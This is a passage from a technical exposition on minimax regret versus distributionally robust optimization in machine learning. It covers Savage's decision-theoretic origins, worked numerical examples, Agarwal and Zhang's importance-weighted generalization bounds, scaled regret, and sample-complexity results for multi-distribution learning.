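In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a later hardness result that doesn't rely on negative probabilities. They prove, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty set of inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, even when the data determine the invariant predictor uniquely. The difficulty lies in searching through subsets of inputs. The result is again worst-case, and Gu and colleagues give an estimator that is efficient when the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. NegDRO's guarantee under additive interventions is another example where structure makes the search unnecessary.

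Interpolation and extrapolation can also differ in how much data they need. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, study diagnostic models trained at $k$ well-funded hospitals and used on rural populations, with no assumption about how the two are related. No method can guarantee a low error on the rural populations, so they set a weaker goal. The hospitals' data rule out every model in the class whose error is too high at any hospital, and the learner must do about as well on the new population as the worst remaining model. If the hospitals' data reveal little about rural patients, some remaining model may do very badly on them, which makes the guarantee weak.

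Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how many different labelings its models can produce. Up to logarithmic factors and for fixed error levels, the learner needs about $dk$ examples in the worst case, but only about $d+k$ to do well on the $k$ hospitals themselves. With $d=100$ and $k=1{,}000$, these are 100,000 and 1,100 examples, ignoring constants. The requirement falls to about $d/\gamma$ if the learner also has to compete with models that fail at a small share $\gamma$ of the hospitals. At $\gamma=1\%$ this is 10,000, however many hospitals there are. This relaxed target gives a weaker guarantee, because the larger set of models may contain a worse one for the new population. A labeled sample from the rural population doesn't reduce the worst-case requirement unless it is nearly large enough to train on alone.

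If environments are randomly sampled from a population, ERM already does fairly well on average. According to *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022), ERM's excess risk with $m$ examples from each of $n$ environments shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt n$. Adding examples per environment, such as more patients per hospital, reduces only the first term. The paper argues that to claim a theoretical advantage over ERM, a method should either converge faster or use models that provably extrapolate without additional data.

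*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) takes the second route, for unseen combinations of known attributes. Suppose the training data contain waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land and landbirds on land, but no landbirds on water. Adding the first and third combinations and subtracting the second gives the missing one. The weights are 1, −1 and 1, which sum to one as in MM-REx, but they apply to the attributes instead of the risks. The result describes pictures that could really be taken. ERM assigns the missing combination a probability of zero because it never occurs in training.

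## Why compare regrets instead of risks?

Minimax regret compares models by their regret, which is the risk minus the lowest risk attainable on the same distribution. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the idea in 1951 because the usual worst-case rule seemed far too pessimistic.

### From statistical decisions to machine learning

Between 1939 and 1950 Abraham Wald recast statistics as the problem of choosing an act without knowing the state of the world. Wald's minimax rule picks the act with the smallest worst-case loss. As Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, recounts, Wald did not distinguish between two meanings of "loss", and Savage separated them in a review of Wald's 1950 book. Let $I(a,s)$ be the income from act $a$ in state $s$. Loss can mean negative income, $-I(a,s)$, or it can mean the shortfall from the best income available in that state:

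$$L(a,s)=\max_{a'}I(a',s)-I(a,s).$$

Savage recommended the second and renamed it regret in 1954. He objected that in some cases under the first, no amount of evidence would change the decision.

Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* gives the example of a planner who knows that an existing treatment works for, say, half of all patients and has trial data on a new one. If the new treatment is worse, any rule that sometimes adopts it has an expected success rate below 50%. Never adopting it therefore has the best worst case, even if all 1,000 patients in a trial recover. But never adopting it has a regret of 0.5 if the new treatment always works. The minimax-regret rule is close to the obvious rule of adopting whichever treatment has the higher success rate. With a trial of 100 patients, the obvious rule falls short of the better treatment by less than one percentage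 point on average, whatever the new treatment's true success rate.

Later work on the criterion mostly derived rules for specific economic models, according to *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024). In supervised learning, researchers used regret mainly to evaluate models and rarely to train them. The exceptions include several earlier minimax-regret estimators cited in *Semi-Supervised Single- and Multi-Domain Regression with Multi-Domain Training* (Michaeli, Eldar and Sapiro, 2018), which itself uses the criterion to recognize spoken digits from silent video when only the audio examples have labels. Agarwal and Zhang then made regret the training objective for distribution shift in general, and Mo and colleagues did the same for data that come in known groups.

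### A constant and a coin

A small example by Agarwal and Zhang illustrates the case against comparing risks. The task is to predict a number under squared error. In the first environment the number is always 0.1, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Prediction | Risk, constant | Risk, coin | Regret, constant | Regret, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
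| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO picks 0.6 because its worst risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Both of these risks occur on the coin, where a prediction $c$ has risk $0.25+(c-0.5)^2$. The 0.25 is the variance of the coin's results, which neither prediction can reduce, so most of each worst risk is noise. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the risk by 0.03 on the coin but raises it by 0.21 on the constant. These differences are the worst regrets of 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, so minimax regret picks 0.3.

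The coin has the higher risk under both predictions, so the constant has no influence on DRO's choice. Decision theorists have long objected to worst-case rules for this reason. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that the axioms John Milnor proposed in 1954 single out the worst-case rule only if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If one state is worse than the others whatever anyone does, the axioms also permit ignoring that state.

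With just two candidates, the result might look like an accident of the numbers. Suppose instead that the prediction can be any number. DRO then picks 0.5, which is the best prediction for the coin alone and has a regret of 0.16 on the constant. Minimax regret still picks 0.3, with a regret of 0.04 in both environments. To see the effect of the noise, keep the second environment's mean at 0.5 and let its variance be $v$. Setting the two risks equal gives DRO's choice,

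$$(c-0.1)^2=v+(c-0.5)^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=0.3+1.25\,v,$$

until $v$ reaches 0.16, after which DRO stays at 0.5. The minimax-regret choice does not depend on $v$.

Mo and colleagues give the corresponding condition for linear regression. Group DRO returns the best model for a single group if that model's risk in its own group is at least as high as its risk in every other group. More noise in a group makes this condition more likely to hold for that group, and when it holds, the other groups don't affect the result.

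### Three baselines

Regret isn't the only way to remove the noise. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) compare three versions of worst-case training under squared error. The first uses the risk itself, the second subtracts the risk of the null model, which always predicts zero, and the third subtracts the risk of the best model in the class.

Suppose that in environment $e$ the label is $Y=f_e(X)+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$ at every input. Here $f_e$ is the true regression function, the average label for each input. Expanding the square gives

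$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f_e(X)-f(X))^2\big]+\sigma_e^2,$$

because the cross term averages to zero. No model can remove $\sigma_e^2$, which is the *noise floor* of the environment. If the comparator class is rich enough to contain $f_e$, the lowest attainable risk is exactly $\sigma_e^2$, and

$$\text{Regret}_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f_e(X)-f(X))^2\big].$$

Regret is then the mean squared distance between the model and the true regression function, as if the labels had no noise.

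A smaller class may not contain $f_e$, but a model with low regret often still makes nearly the same predictions as the best model in the class. Agarwal and Zhang prove that under squared error, if the class contains every average of its members, a model's regret is at least the mean squared distance between its predictions and those of the best model.

The null model's risk is $\mathbb{E}_e[f_e(X)^2]+\sigma_e^2$, so subtracting it removes the noise too. But it also removes $\mathbb{E}_e[f_e(X)^2]$, which measures how strong the signal is. Minimising the largest difference from the null model is known as *maximin*, because it maximises the smallest improvement over predicting zero. The constant and the coin show how much the baseline matters when any prediction is allowed:

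| Subtracted from the risk | Constant | Coin | Chosen prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risk of always predicting 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Risk of the best prediction | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Maximin goes to the opposite extreme from DRO. The constant environment determines its choice, because predicting zero is already nearly right there and leaves little room for improvement. Risk extrapolation failed in simulations when it used a similar baseline, the variance of the label, which also mixes signal with noise.

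Mo and colleagues describe the difference geometrically for linear regression when the inputs have the same covariance in every group. Each group has its own best coefficient vector. Maximin chooses the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of these vectors, while minimax regret chooses the center of the smallest ball (in general, an ellipsoid) that encloses them. With one input and slopes of 2 and 4 in two groups, maximin picks 2 and minimax regret picks 3. If any group has a slope of zero, maximin predicts zero in every group.

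This pull towards zero has a use, though Mo and colleagues doubt that it is desirable. Suppose the slopes are 1.5 and −0.5, the input has mean zero and variance 1, and there is no noise. Minimax regret picks a slope of 0.5, which has a risk of 1 in the second group, four times the risk of predicting zero there. Maximin picks zero. It never does worse than the null model in any group. This guarantee is useful when predicting zero means leaving things as they are, for instance when the model estimates a treatment's effect.

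### A case where DRO chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example with two distributions and three models that counts against their own method. The third model's risk on the first distribution is slightly above 0.5, set to 0.51 in the table.

| Model | Risk on $P_1$ | Risk on $P_2$ | Worst risk | Worst regret | Worst regret without $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | – |
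| $f_2$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

DRO selects $f_3$ and minimax regret selects $f_2$. Agarwal and Zhang call DRO's choice "arguably" the right one, which seems right because $f_2$ lowers the risk on $P_1$ by only 0.01 compared with $f_3$ and raises it on $P_2$ by 0.50. They suggest that minimax regret can select a worse model like this in practice when the best models for different distributions differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting. In this example, $f_1$ is perfect on $P_1$ and useless on $P_2$, yet every other model's regret on $P_1$ is measured against it.

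Deleting $f_1$ changes the choice under minimax regret but not under DRO, even though neither method would select $f_1$. Without it, the lowest attainable risk on $P_1$ rises from 0 to 0.50, so the worst regret of $f_3$ falls from 0.51 to 0.01 and minimax regret switches from $f_2$ to $f_3$.

Part of the problem comes from taking a maximum, which DRO also does. DRO would select a model with risks of 0.50 and 0.50 over one with risks of 0.51 and 0, because only the largest risk counts. The dependence on $f_1$, however, is specific to regret.

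### Irrelevant alternatives

Minimax regret sometimes violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the axiom that adding or removing an option nobody would choose should not change the choice among the rest. Manski explains this objection, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954. In machine learning, the selected model can therefore depend on which other models the researcher included in the comparator class.

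Savage had already answered a version of the objection in 1951. He saw the minimax rule as one for groups whose members disagree about the state of the world, where it limits "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion". A new option can reasonably change the compromise, because some members may prefer it to everything else. Suppose one member is sure that the test data will come from $P_1$ and another is sure of $P_2$. With $f_1$ available, the first member gives up 0.51 under $f_3$ and the second gives up nothing, whereas each gives up 0.50 under $f_2$. Without $f_1$, the first member gives up only 0.01 under $f_3$.

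This reply shows that the switch is coherent, but it doesn't make $f_2$ a good compromise, because the second member would have to give up 0.50 so that the first could save 0.01.

A decision-maker who assigned probabilities to $P_1$ and $P_2$ would never switch this way. As under ERM, subtracting baselines would not change the ranking of the models, so $f_1$ could not affect the comparison between the other two. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) treats violations of the axiom as the observable sign of *ambiguity*, or uncertainty without definite probabilities. On this account, someone who has no probabilities for the test distributions should not expect to satisfy the axiom.

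DRO violates a different consistency requirement, because errors shared by every model can change its choice. Suppose another system handles half of all cases, with a risk of 1 on $P_1$ and 0 on $P_2$, and we choose among $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ for the other half. The overall risks on $P_1$ and $P_2$ are then 0.50 and 0.50 with $f_1$, 0.75 and 0.45 with $f_2$, and 0.755 and 0.20 with $f_3$. DRO switches from $f_3$ to $f_1$, although the other system makes the same errors whichever model we choose. Regret subtracts those shared errors, so every regret halves and minimax regret still selects $f_2$.

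Nordbrock (1974) tries to repair the criterion in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, which lists eight properties that a rational criterion should have. None of the common criteria satisfies all eight. An iterated form of minimax regret does, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, and Nordbrock gives examples to show that these conditions are necessary. For a trained model, a more practical safeguard is to check whether changing the comparator class changes the choice.

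### When the two criteria agree

If the lowest attainable risk is the same on every distribution in the uncertainty set, regret is risk minus a constant, so DRO and minimax regret rank all models identically. With squared error and a rich model class, this condition means that the noise floor is the same on every distribution. DRO and minimax regret also choose the same model, apart from ties, when a single model is best on every distribution.

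Nearly equal floors are almost as good. Write $r_P$ for the lowest attainable risk on $P$, and suppose these values differ by at most $\delta$. The worst regret of DRO's model is at most its worst risk minus the smallest $r_P$. Its worst risk is no higher than that of the minimax-regret model, which is at most that model's worst regret plus the largest $r_P$. Putting these together,

$$\max_P\text{Regret}_P(f_{\text{DRO}})\ \le\ \max_P\text{Regret}_P(f_{\text{MRO}})+\delta.$$

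For the constant and the coin, with any prediction allowed, $\delta$ is 0.25 and the actual difference is $0.16-0.04=0.12$. When the floors differ by only about a percentage point, estimating them helps little.

The two criteria can agree even when the floors differ widely. Michaeli and colleagues consider a label $Y$ that depends on two inputs, such as sound $X_1$ and image $X_2$. The learner has labeled recordings, labeled images and many unlabeled pairs, but no labeled pairs. These data determine the best predictor from each input alone, within some chosen class, but not how the label depends on both inputs together. The uncertainty set contains every joint distribution that fits the data and has a given value of $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. Michaeli and colleagues prove that minimax risk and minimax regret lead to the same predictor, the best sum of a function of the sound and a function of the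 image.

In one of their examples the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1, $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=1$, and the best linear predictors from each input are $0.1X_1$ and $0.2X_2$. Both criteria choose $0.1X_1+0.2X_2$. Its risk is $1-0.01-0.04=0.95$ under every distribution in the set, but the noise floor varies widely. If the rest of $Y$ is pure noise, the floor is 0.95 and the regret is 0. If instead

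$$Y=0.1X_1+0.2X_2+\sqrt{0.95}\,X_1X_2,$$

there is no noise at all, and the regret is 0.95.

The criteria agree here because the uncertainty set is symmetric. For every distribution in it, reversing the sign of the error $Y-(0.1X_1+0.2X_2)$ gives another distribution that fits the data equally well. If a different predictor comes closer to the label under one of the two, it is further away under the other by at least as much.

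The minimax-regret and minimax-risk predictors no longer agree when only the sound is available at test time. The minimax-regret predictor is still simple. It averages the two-input prediction over the images that occur with that sound. Michaeli and colleagues found the minimax-risk problem much harder and left it unsolved.

### When the loss itself matters

Regret measures how well a developer has used the available models, but the people affected by the predictions bear the whole risk. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much when every other model would also have been wrong. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ in the three-model example are two groups of people, choosing $f_2$ over $f_3$ more than doubles the second group's loss to reduce the first group's loss by 0.01.

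Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off group would prefer DRO's choice even for the constant and the coin, where it lowers the highest risk from 0.29 to 0.26 and raises the other risk from 0.04 to 0.25. Most people would probably think the reduction too small to justify the increase, but that is a disagreement about values, which a theorem about noise can't settle.

Fixed safety limits also apply to risk. If a regulator required a risk below 0.28 in both environments, only 0.6 of the original two predictions would pass, and minimax regret would select the other one. The decision whether to use a model at all also depends on risk, since a model with zero regret can still have an error rate of 40%.

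Regret also leaves out any error that the chosen models cannot remove with the inputs they are given. For patients who have had fewer tests, the best available model has zero regret, however high its error rate. Some of that error comes from missing information. The hospital could reduce it by running more tests, but a developer who looks only at regret would have no reason to ask for them.

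## What guarantees does minimax regret give on unseen distributions?

The examples so far treated every risk as known. In practice, a learner has only a sample, often from a single training distribution, and no data from the distributions where people will use the model. Agarwal and Zhang prove that the minimax-regret model still has low regret on every distribution in a stated family if the sample is large enough and some model in the class has low regret on all of them.

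### One sample, many test distributions

The proof relies on *importance weights*. The weight of an example $z$ is how many times more likely it is under a test distribution $P$ than under the training distribution $P_0$:

$$w(z)=\frac{dP(z)}{dP_0(z)}.$$

Multiplying each training loss by its weight and averaging gives an estimate of the risk on $P$, although every example came from $P_0$:

$$\hat R_w(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(z_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

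The training set has 9,000 patients from a large hospital and 1,000 from a small one. To represent a region where half the patients go to each, we give the large hospital's patients a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ and the small hospital's patients a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. To represent the small hospital alone, the weights are 0 and 10. The model with error rates of 5% at the large hospital and 50% at the small one has a weighted error of 27.5% with the first weights and 50% with the second.

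The uncertainty set is then a family $\mathcal W$ of weight functions, one for each test distribution. Weights that depend only on the inputs describe covariate shift. Agarwal and Zhang also apply the idea to logged decisions. Suppose a website wants to predict clicks under new rules for choosing what to show. If the current rule shows an item to 10% of a group of visitors and a new rule would show it to 50%, each record of that item being shown to the group gets a weight of 5.

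Minimax regret optimisation selects the model with the smallest worst regret in the weighted sample:

$$\hat f_{\text{MRO}}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{w\in\mathcal W}\Big[\hat R_w(f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\hat R_w(f')\Big].$$

The method does not learn the weights. Someone has to supply them.

### The general bound

Theorem 2 of Agarwal and Zhang assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, that a small change in a prediction changes the loss only slightly, and that $\mathcal W$ is finite. Let $B_w$ be an upper bound on the weights in $w$, and let $\sigma_w^2$ be an upper bound on the average of $w(z)^2$ over the training distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in the family satisfies

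$$\text{Regret}_w(\hat f_{\text{MRO}})\ \le\ \text{Regret}_\star+\max_{w'\in\mathcal W}\varepsilon_{w'},\qquad \varepsilon_w=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2D}{n}}+\frac{B_wD}{n}\right).$$

Here $\text{Regret}_\star=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\max_{w}\text{Regret}_w(f)$ is the lowest worst-case regret that any model in the class could reach with unlimited data. In the example of the constant and the coin, it is 0.04 when any prediction is allowed, and a larger sample does not lower it. The other term is the sampling error. The complexity measure $D$ grows with $\ln|\mathcal W|$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ and the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the whole class closely.

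The shift affects the error through $\sigma_w^2$. For the small hospital alone, $\sigma_w^2$ is $0.1\times10^2=10$, so with $n=10{,}000$ the leading term is $\sqrt{D/1{,}000}$. That is the error we would expect from an unweighted sample of 1,000, the number of patients who came from that hospital. For the region with equal shares, $\sigma_w^2$ is 2.78, so the sample is equivalent to an unweighted one of about 3,600 patients.

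The proof starts with a single model $f$ and weight function $w$. The estimate $\hat R_w(f)$ is an average of independent terms, each at most $B_w$, so Bernstein's inequality limits how far it deviates from its mean. Applying the inequality to every $w$ and every model in a finite set that approximates the class gives a bound that holds for all models and weights at once.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest of the resulting errors. Every estimated risk is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and so is the estimated lowest risk, so every estimated regret is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. The selected model has the smallest estimated worst regret, so its estimate is no larger than the best model's, which is at most $\text{Regret}_\star+2\varepsilon$. The selected model's true worst regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ above its estimate, and therefore at most $\text{Regret}_\star+4\varepsilon$.

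### What the same argument gives for DRO

For DRO, the corresponding bound is

$$R_w(\hat f_{\text{DRO}})\ \le\ \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\max_{w'\in\mathcal W}R_{w'}(f)+\max_{w'\in\mathcal W}\varepsilon_{w'}.$$

Suppose two environments have noise floors of 0.1 and 1, and a single model reaches both. Rescaling the loss to fit between 0 and 1 changes only the constants. With enough data, the regret bound guarantees that the MRO model's risk is near 0.1 in the quiet environment and near 1 in the noisy one, while the DRO bound is near 1 in both.

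DRO can actually do this badly. Suppose the environments are adults and children, and the model makes one prediction for each group. The label has mean 0 in both groups, with variance 0.1 for adults and 1 for children. The lowest possible worst risk is 1, and DRO reaches it by predicting 0 for children and any $c$ between about −0.95 and 0.95 for adults, because the adults' risk of $c^2+0.1$ is then at most 1. Minimax regret requires 0 for both. DRO's weaker guarantee matters here only because the model can treat the two groups differently; if it had to make the same prediction for everyone, DRO would also choose 0.

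In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), the bounds for ERM, DRO and another robust method include the difference between the lowest attainable losses on the training and test distributions. The paper calls this difference irreducible because it does not depend on the learning algorithm. Theorem 2 has no such term because MRO estimates the lowest loss on each test distribution separately, which it can do only because it has the weights.

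### Faster rates for squared error

Sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ falls slowly: halving it takes four times as much data. Theorem 4 improves on this for squared error when labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1 and the class contains every average of its members. With $B$ the largest weight in the family,

$$\text{Regret}_w(\hat f_{\text{MRO}})\ \le\ \text{Regret}_\star+O\!\left(\sqrt{\text{Regret}_\star\cdot\frac{BD}{n}}+\frac{BD}{n}\right).$$

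If one model has zero regret on every distribution, only the term of order $1/n$ remains.

Regret compares two models on the same examples, so much of the noise cancels. For example, if the label is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0. The loss of predicting 0.1 has a variance of 0.249, but the difference between that loss and the loss of predicting 0 has a variance of only 0.027. When the prediction improves to 0.01, the variance of the difference drops to 0.0003, while the variance of the loss only drops to 0.222.

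Agarwal and Zhang show that, in general, the variance of the weighted difference is at most $16B_w\,\text{Regret}_w(f)$. A model with regret $r$ therefore has a sampling error of order $\sqrt{Br/n}$. It can look better than the best model only if $r$ is smaller than this error, so $r$ must be at most of order $B/n$.

Their Proposition 6 states that DRO's worst-case risk can still converge at order $1/\sqrt n$ under the same assumptions. In their example, the label is $\mu_1\pm1$ in one environment and $\mu_2\pm1$ in the other, with means one unit apart. The best single prediction is the midpoint, which has a worst-case risk of 1.25. With 10,000 examples split equally between the environments, DRO typically misses the midpoint by about 0.01. The worst-case risk rises by about the same amount, because any move away from the midpoint takes the prediction further from one of the means.

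Agarwal and Zhang present this as an advantage of regret, but MRO does no better on this example. It picks the midpoint of the two sample means, which is also off by about 0.01. Theorem 4 allows for this because $\text{Regret}_\star$ is 0.25, so the term of order $1/\sqrt n$ does not vanish.

The example of adults and children shows the advantage more clearly. If both groups have the same noise, with values of −1, 0 and 1, and we take 5,000 examples of each, the two sample variances will typically differ by a little under 0.01 by chance. In the group with the smaller sample variance, DRO's objective is then the same for every prediction whose squared distance from the sample mean is less than that difference, so DRO's excess risk can be nearly 0.01. MRO predicts both sample means, and its excess risk is about 0.0001 in each group.

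### Scaling the regrets

Theorem 2 charges every distribution the largest sampling error in the family, so one distant distribution weakens the guarantee for all the others. *Scaled MRO* divides each regret by a number $c_w$ before taking the maximum. In the general case,

$$c_w=\hat\sigma_w+\frac{B_w}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\sigma_w^2$ is the average squared weight in the sample. Theorem 7 then gives

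$$\text{Regret}_w(\hat f_{\text{SMRO}})\ \le\ c_w\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\max_{w'\in\mathcal W}\frac{\text{Regret}_{w'}(f)}{c_{w'}}+D\cdot O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}}+\frac{B_w}{n}\right).$$

The sampling error now depends only on the distribution in question, but it contains $D$ instead of the $\sqrt D$ in Theorem 2. Theorem 8 gives the corresponding result for squared error and convex classes, with $c_w=B_w$.

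If one model is best on every distribution, the first term is zero. With squared error, the bound is then of order $B_wD/n$. $B_w$ is 1 for the original mix of hospital patients and 10 for the small hospital alone, so the bound is ten times tighter for the original mix. Unscaled MRO has the looser bound in both cases.

When no model is best everywhere, scaling can increase regret on environments with less data. Suppose the constant supplies 90% of the training data and the coin 10%, so that their largest weights are 10/9 and 10. MRO predicts 0.3, with a regret of 0.04 on each. Scaled MRO predicts 0.2, with regrets of 0.01 on the constant and 0.09 on the coin. ERM would predict 0.14, with a regret of 0.13 on the coin, so scaling moves the prediction part of the way back to ERM's.

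*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and Tu, 2023) also derives rates that differ between distributions. Its rates are for a training algorithm when the distributions supply different amounts of data.

### Mixtures and new regression functions

Freni and colleagues show that low regret in the training environments extends to all their mixtures. For every model $f$,

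$$\max_{\lambda_e\ge0,\ \sum_e\lambda_e=1}\text{Regret}_{\sum_e\lambda_eP_e}(f)=\max_e\text{Regret}_{P_e}(f).$$

For risks this was immediate, but regret needs one more step. The lowest risk on a mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest risks in its parts, because a single model has to serve all the parts. Subtracting this larger baseline gives

$$\text{Regret}_{\sum_e\lambda_eP_e}(f)\ \le\ \sum_e\lambda_e\,\text{Regret}_{P_e}(f)\ \le\ \max_e\text{Regret}_{P_e}(f).$$

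Regret is a convex function of the mixture weights, so it is largest at a single environment. For instance, predicting 0.3 has zero regret on an equal mixture of the constant and the coin, because the mixture's mean is 0.3.

This makes the finite family in Theorem 2 less restrictive than it looks, because weights for ten environments also cover the infinitely many mixtures of them, with no increase in $D$. But the argument requires non-negative mixture weights, so it does not apply to the extrapolated distributions of MM-REx.

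Some new environments are not mixtures at all. If the label follows a line with slope 2 in one environment and slope 4 in another, a mixture scatters the data around both lines, while a new environment might have a single line with slope 3. Freni and colleagues prove that the worst training regret also bounds the regret in any environment whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones, $\sum_kq_kf_k$ with non-negative $q_k$ that sum to one. Under squared error the regret there is

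$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_kq_kf_k(X)-f(X)\Big)^2\Big],$$

which is convex in the weights $q_k$. If the input has mean zero and variance 1, a model with slope 3 has a regret of 1 when the true slope is 2 or 4, and less at any slope between them. At a slope of 5 its regret is 4, but that slope lies outside the guarantee.

The result requires every environment to have the same input distribution, and the comparator class to contain all the averaged regression functions. If the variance of the input rose to 4, for example, the regret at slope 4 would rise from 1 to 4. The noise can differ freely between environments. A similar guarantee for raw squared error requires equal noise, because a noisier new environment raises the risk of every model.

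When the inputs do shift, unlabeled examples from the test distribution can help. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use these examples to set the input distribution, then take the worst case only over mixtures of the training environments' label distributions. They prove fast convergence for cross-entropy loss. Because their objective uses risk rather than regret, it does not correct for differences in noise between environments.

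Mo and colleagues treat the observed groups as a random sample from a larger population of groups. They aim to limit the worst regret over every group that could occur, and their guarantee covers unseen groups that the observed ones approximate. This works less well when unusual groups are rare, because the sample may miss them. If 1% of hospitals have some unusual feature, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

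### How much data several distributions require

With $k$ equally large environments, the weight for any one of them is $k$. To bring the sampling error down to $\epsilon$, Theorem 2 needs about $kD/\epsilon^2$ examples, and Theorem 4 needs about $kD/\epsilon$ when one model is best everywhere. Learning each environment separately would take roughly as many examples, so the bounds show no benefit from shared structure.

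Research on *multi-distribution learning* studies how many fewer examples a learner needs when it can choose how many to draw from each of $k$ distributions. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) summarises earlier results for a class of classifiers with VC dimension $d$. About $(d+k)/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case error, or $(d+k)/\epsilon$ if some classifier makes no errors.

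They then prove that the faster rate does not survive ordinary label noise. Suppose the same classifier is best on all $k$ distributions and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The learner still needs at least about

$$\frac d\epsilon+k\min\!\left(\frac1{\epsilon^2},\frac d\epsilon\right)$$

examples. The second term comes from checking the classifier on each distribution. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of $25\%+\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, and the only way around this is to learn that distribution separately, at a cost of $d/\epsilon$.

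Regret is harder still, because the lowest error on each distribution is unknown. Hanashiro and colleagues show that competing with that error adds at least about $k\sqrt d/\epsilon$ examples. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, this adds 1,000 examples per distribution, while checking against a known error rate takes 100. The added number is larger than the number needed for checking only when $\epsilon$ is above $1/\sqrt d$, so it matters most for complex models and modest accuracy.

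Noise still increases the number of labels needed when the learner chooses which examples to label. In *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, Zhang (2025) proves that a term of order $k\nu/\epsilon^2$ is unavoidable for learners that must return a classifier from the given class, where $\nu$ is the lowest achievable worst-case error.

### Where the guarantees stop

The assumption of bounded weights excludes some ordinary shifts. For example, if the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and their mean moves from 0 to 1, the weight is $e^{x-1/2}$, which has no upper bound, although the average squared weight is only 2.72. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work on importance weighting assumes either bounded weights or unbounded weights that are known exactly.

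Bounded weights also make the problem easier for other methods. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that a model trained only on the original data can then have the same convergence rate on the test distribution. For squared error under covariate shift, if the class contains the true regression function, a model's regret is its mean squared distance from that function, and reweighting can multiply this by at most $B_w$. ERM then has regret of order $B_wD/n$ on every test distribution, the same as the guarantee for scaled MRO. The case for minimax regret is therefore strongest when the class is too simple to contain that function and the best model changes with the distribution.

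A large family of weights is a smaller problem, since going from a thousand distributions to a million only doubles $\ln|\mathcal W|$. Agarwal and Zhang also give a formula, without the $\ln|\mathcal W|$ term, for the worst regret over *all* weights up to a bound $B$. But these weights let the labels shift along with the inputs, so minimizing this regret protects against much more than covariate shift.

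No weighting can represent examples that the training distribution never produces, so minimax regret, like risk extrapolation, gives no guarantee for the snowy country.

The theorems also describe the exact minimiser of the training objective, which training a neural network may not find. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the risk-based problem for a single neuron with arbitrary label noise. Its efficient algorithm guarantees a loss within a constant factor of the best, plus a small error. No polynomial-time algorithm can reduce that factor to 1 in this setting, even with only one group.

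The bound is of little use when $\text{Regret}_\star$ is large. For example, a class that contains both the original and the swapped labelings of cats and dogs has a $\text{Regret}_\star$ of at least one half.

A large $\text{Regret}_\star$ is less of an obstacle when the input reveals which group an example belongs to. In *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) allow the predictor to combine several models, so it need not belong to the comparator class. Their algorithm treats each model-group pair as an expert that is active only on examples from that group. It goes through the training examples in order and gives more weight to pairs that have predicted well while active. For a new input, the algorithm considers only the groups that contain that input and draws a model at random according to the average weights.

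With finite numbers of models $|\mathcal F|$ and groups $|\mathcal G|$, the regret on a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)}{np}},$$

with no $\text{Regret}_\star$ term. For 1,000 models, ten groups and a group of 1,000 patients, this is about 0.10, ignoring constants. Under an extra condition the square root disappears, and the figure is about 0.01. One way to meet the condition is for the group's best model to beat every different model by a fixed margin in each part of the group where the other group memberships are the same. A margin over the group as a whole is not enough. The algorithm doesn't need to know which groups meet the condition, and those that fail it keep the slower rate.

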